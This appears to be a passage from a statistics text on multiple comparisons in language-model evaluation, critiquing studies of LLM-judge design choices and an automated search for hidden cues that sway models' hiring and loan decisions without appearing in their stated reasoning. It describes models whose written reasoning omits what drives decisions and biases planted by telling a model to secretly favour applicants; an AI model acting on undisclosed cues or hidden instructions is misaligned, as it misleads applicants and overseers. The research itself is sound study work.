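Like McNemar's test, Cochran's Q does not detect changes that cancel out, as a large comparison of judge designs shows. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) combined ten models, three prompt lengths and two levels of reasoning effort into 60 designs. Each design judged whether a model's answer to each of 600 difficult questions was correct, given the verified answer. All 60 designs agreed on 429 items, and at least 90% agreed on another 124. The researchers called the remaining 47 ambiguous.

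The table shows how often a verdict switched when only one design choice changed. The researchers applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction separately to each difficulty level.

| Design choice | Switched, all items | Switched, ambiguous items | Q test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of prompt | 2.5% | 17.5% | significant |
| Reasoning effort | 2.0% | 13.5% | not significant |
| Model | 4.1% | 36.5% | significant |

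Changing the reasoning effort switched nearly as many verdicts as changing the prompt, but those switches went in both directions. On the ambiguous items, about 190 of 1,410 verdicts switched, yet the published error rates imply that the number of "correct" verdicts changed by only about ten. The longest prompt, by contrast, made judges stricter than the shortest one did, switching 2.5% of verdicts from "correct" to "incorrect" and only 0.6% the other way.

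Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that low reasoning effort affects neither accuracy nor leniency. Their data support this for averages, but don't support the claim that a single verdict on a hard case would be the same. The data also don't show that effort caused the switches in verdict, because the study reports no repeat runs of the same design and some of the switches may be due to chance.

### Partial pooling

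Instead of testing each edit separately, a multilevel model can treat the 12 effects as draws from a common distribution. It estimates the average effect and the standard deviation τ of the true effects, then pulls each estimate towards the average:

pooled estimate = average + B × (observed shift − average), where B = τ²/(τ² + SE²)

If the average shift is 1 point and both τ and the standard error are 1.4 points, B is ½. An edit with an observed shift of 5 points then gets a pooled estimate of 3 points.

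The argument for using a pooled model instead of a multiple-comparisons correction is that it addresses the cause of the problem. Extreme estimates are the most likely to be partly luck, and the model pulls them furthest toward the average. If the edits hardly differ, the estimate of τ will be near zero and every edit's estimate will be close to the average. In the detective-story study, a pooled model would put all four kinds of rewriting close to the overall 8.6 points, which is a better summary than four nonsignificant results.

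However, the model gives no guarantee about false positives and depends on the edits being of a similar kind. Suppose 11 edits do nothing and one shifts verdicts by 10 points, with a standard error of 2. A model that assumes normally distributed effects would typically pull that estimate down to about 7 points and push the other 11 slightly above zero. With few edits, τ, the spread of true effects across edits, is also very uncertain.

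A study can use both methods. A corrected test can show which edits have any effect, while pooled estimates are better for comparing edits and planning the next study.

### An automated search for hidden cues

The number of tests grows further when a language model proposes the edits. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built a system to find cues that change a model's decisions but are not cited in its written reasoning. They tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, with 1,336 to 2,500 applications per task.

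OpenAI's o3 read 30 applications per task and proposed cues that might matter, without seeing any decisions. Another model wrote two versions of each application, one with the cue and one without it or with its opposite, and a third model checked whether the versions differed in anything else. This check removed 235 of 556 candidates, or 42%. For example, lengthening a résumé nearly always also added achievements.

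For each remaining cue, the system ran McNemar's test on the decisions for the two versions. It dropped a cue if the model cited it as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary responses or, later, in more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. The Bonferroni correction covered all the cues that entered testing for a given model and task.

To save money, the system tested about 200 applications first and roughly doubled the number at each stage. Each look at the data is another chance of a false positive, and O'Brien-Fleming limits reduce this problem by making early success very hard. If t is the share of the applications used so far and α′ the corrected limit, the p-value at that stage must be below

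2 × [1 − Φ(z(α′/2)/√t)]

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For the 75 cues tested on the loan decisions of Google's Gemma 3 27B, the limits are roughly as follows.

| Applications used | Limit for the p-value |
|---|---|
| 800 | .000000002 |
| 1,490 | .00001 |
| 2,191 | .00028 |
| 2,500 | .00067 |

The system also stopped testing a cue if, after at least 25 changed decisions, a simulation put the cue's chance of reaching significance below 1%, a rule known as futility stopping. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that the two rules cut the number of tested pairs by about 40% and the total cost from about $7,500 to $5,000.

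The search found 52 effects of between 1.5 and 6 percentage points, averaging 3.4. Most concerned gender or ethnicity, but writing formality also mattered. Gemma 3 27B approved formally worded loan applications 4.4 points more often than casual ones, and Gemma 3 12B 3.3 points more often. The system found the effect on the 12B model with four of five random seeds.

Part of the 4.4-point shift may come from content rather than formality. In a printed example, the casual applicant wants "a nice vacation", while the formal one wants a "much-needed" vacation with the family, which is a better reason for a loan. The effect also didn't appear in hiring, where the shift was −1.3 points (p = .15).

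The list can omit effects that matter to someone studying style. Better English raised acceptance in hiring by 21.5 points in one test, but it appeared as a reason in 79% of the model's responses, so it doesn't count as a hidden cue. The system also had trouble with small effects. It detected 34 of 40 biases that the researchers planted by telling a model to secretly favour certain applicants, but those biases were extreme, because the instruction was to always approve one group and always reject the other.

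### Do the limits and intervals hold up?

The formula for the O'Brien-Fleming limits gives the total false positive probability allowed up to a given stage. Each stage's limit should be calculated from the increase in that total since the previous stage. Arcuschin and colleagues instead use the total itself as the limit at every stage, and the full α′ again at the last one, so the false positive rate per cue is somewhat above α′.

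With the stages in the table, the rate is about 12% above α′, so the guaranteed limit on the family-wise error rate is about 5.6% instead of 5%. Even with a test after every application, the rate could not go much above 2α′. The true family-wise rate may well be below 5%, because Bonferroni's correction is usually stricter than necessary, particularly when several cues are near-duplicates, as six of the gender cues in hiring are.

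The choice of family matters more. Seven models and three tasks make 21 families, each with its own 5% limit on the chance of a false positive. If no cue had an effect and every family reached its limit, the chance of at least one false positive in the study would be 66%. But Bonferroni's correction also limits the expected number of false positives to 0.05 per family, or about one in the whole study, so nearly all of the 52 effects are likely to be real differences between the two versions.

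All 52 effects passed a test far stricter than the usual 5% level, but the reported confidence intervals suggest much weaker evidence, since only 35 exclude zero. For example, GPT-4.1's preference for female loan applicants is estimated at 1.7 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 4.2.

The contradiction arises because the intervals treat the decisions on the two versions of an application as if they came from different applications. For formal tone on Gemma 3 27B, the printed interval is 1.4 to 7.3 points. The p-value of .000000008 implies that about 130 of 1,490 decisions changed. A paired interval based on that count is about 2.9 to 5.9 points, half as wide as the printed one.

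### Estimates selected for being significant

Arcuschin and colleagues say their hiring effects should be read as lower bounds, because their strict significance limits suppress borderline findings. Strict limits hide some real effects, but the estimates that pass are exaggerated, as in small studies. Suppose a cue has a true effect of 2 points, a standard error of 0.75 and a limit of 3.4 standard errors. The estimate has to reach 2.55 points to be significant, which happens in 23% of studies, and the average significant estimate is 3.0 points. Stopping early adds to the exaggeration, because a study is most likely to stop when its estimate happens to be high.

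Ranking edits by their estimated effects also exaggerates the largest one, even without a significance test. If 12 edits all shift verdicts by 2 points and each estimate has an independent standard error of 1.4, the largest estimate will average 4.3 points. A paper that named that edit the "most persuasive style" would have selected it by chance and, on average, reported about twice its true effect.

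The most reliable remedy is to estimate the effect again on items that played no part in the selection. Gemma's test of formal tone stopped after 1,490 loan applications, which left 1,010 unused. Judging both versions of those applications would have given an estimate unaffected by the selection. If researchers don't expect to have items left over, they can set some aside at the start, although this reduces the power of the initial tests to detect effects.

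In one robustness check, the researchers wrote new versions for nine hiring cues and tested them all on Gemma 3 12B, using the same applications as before. The system had flagged four of the cues, with effects of 2.8 to 5.1 points on the models where it found them. In the new test, those four averaged 1.6 points, while the five unflagged cues averaged 2.0. The change of model may explain much of the drop, but the result still suggests that the cues flagged as significant are not necessarily the strongest.

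Without new data, researchers can widen the intervals. If they report intervals for only the 5 significant edits out of 12, each should have a confidence level of 1 − 0.05 × 5/12, or 97.9%. For independent estimates, this keeps the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true value at 5% or less. The wider intervals use a multiplier of 2.31 on the standard error instead of 1.96, but the estimates remain too high.

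Researchers can correct an estimate by finding the true effect that would produce the observed value on average among significant results. In the example above, this lowers an observed shift of 3.0 points to 2.0. The correction is largest for estimates that barely pass the limit. The estimated effect of formal tone on Gemma 3 27B passed its limit easily, so the correction lowers it only from 4.4 to about 4.2 points.
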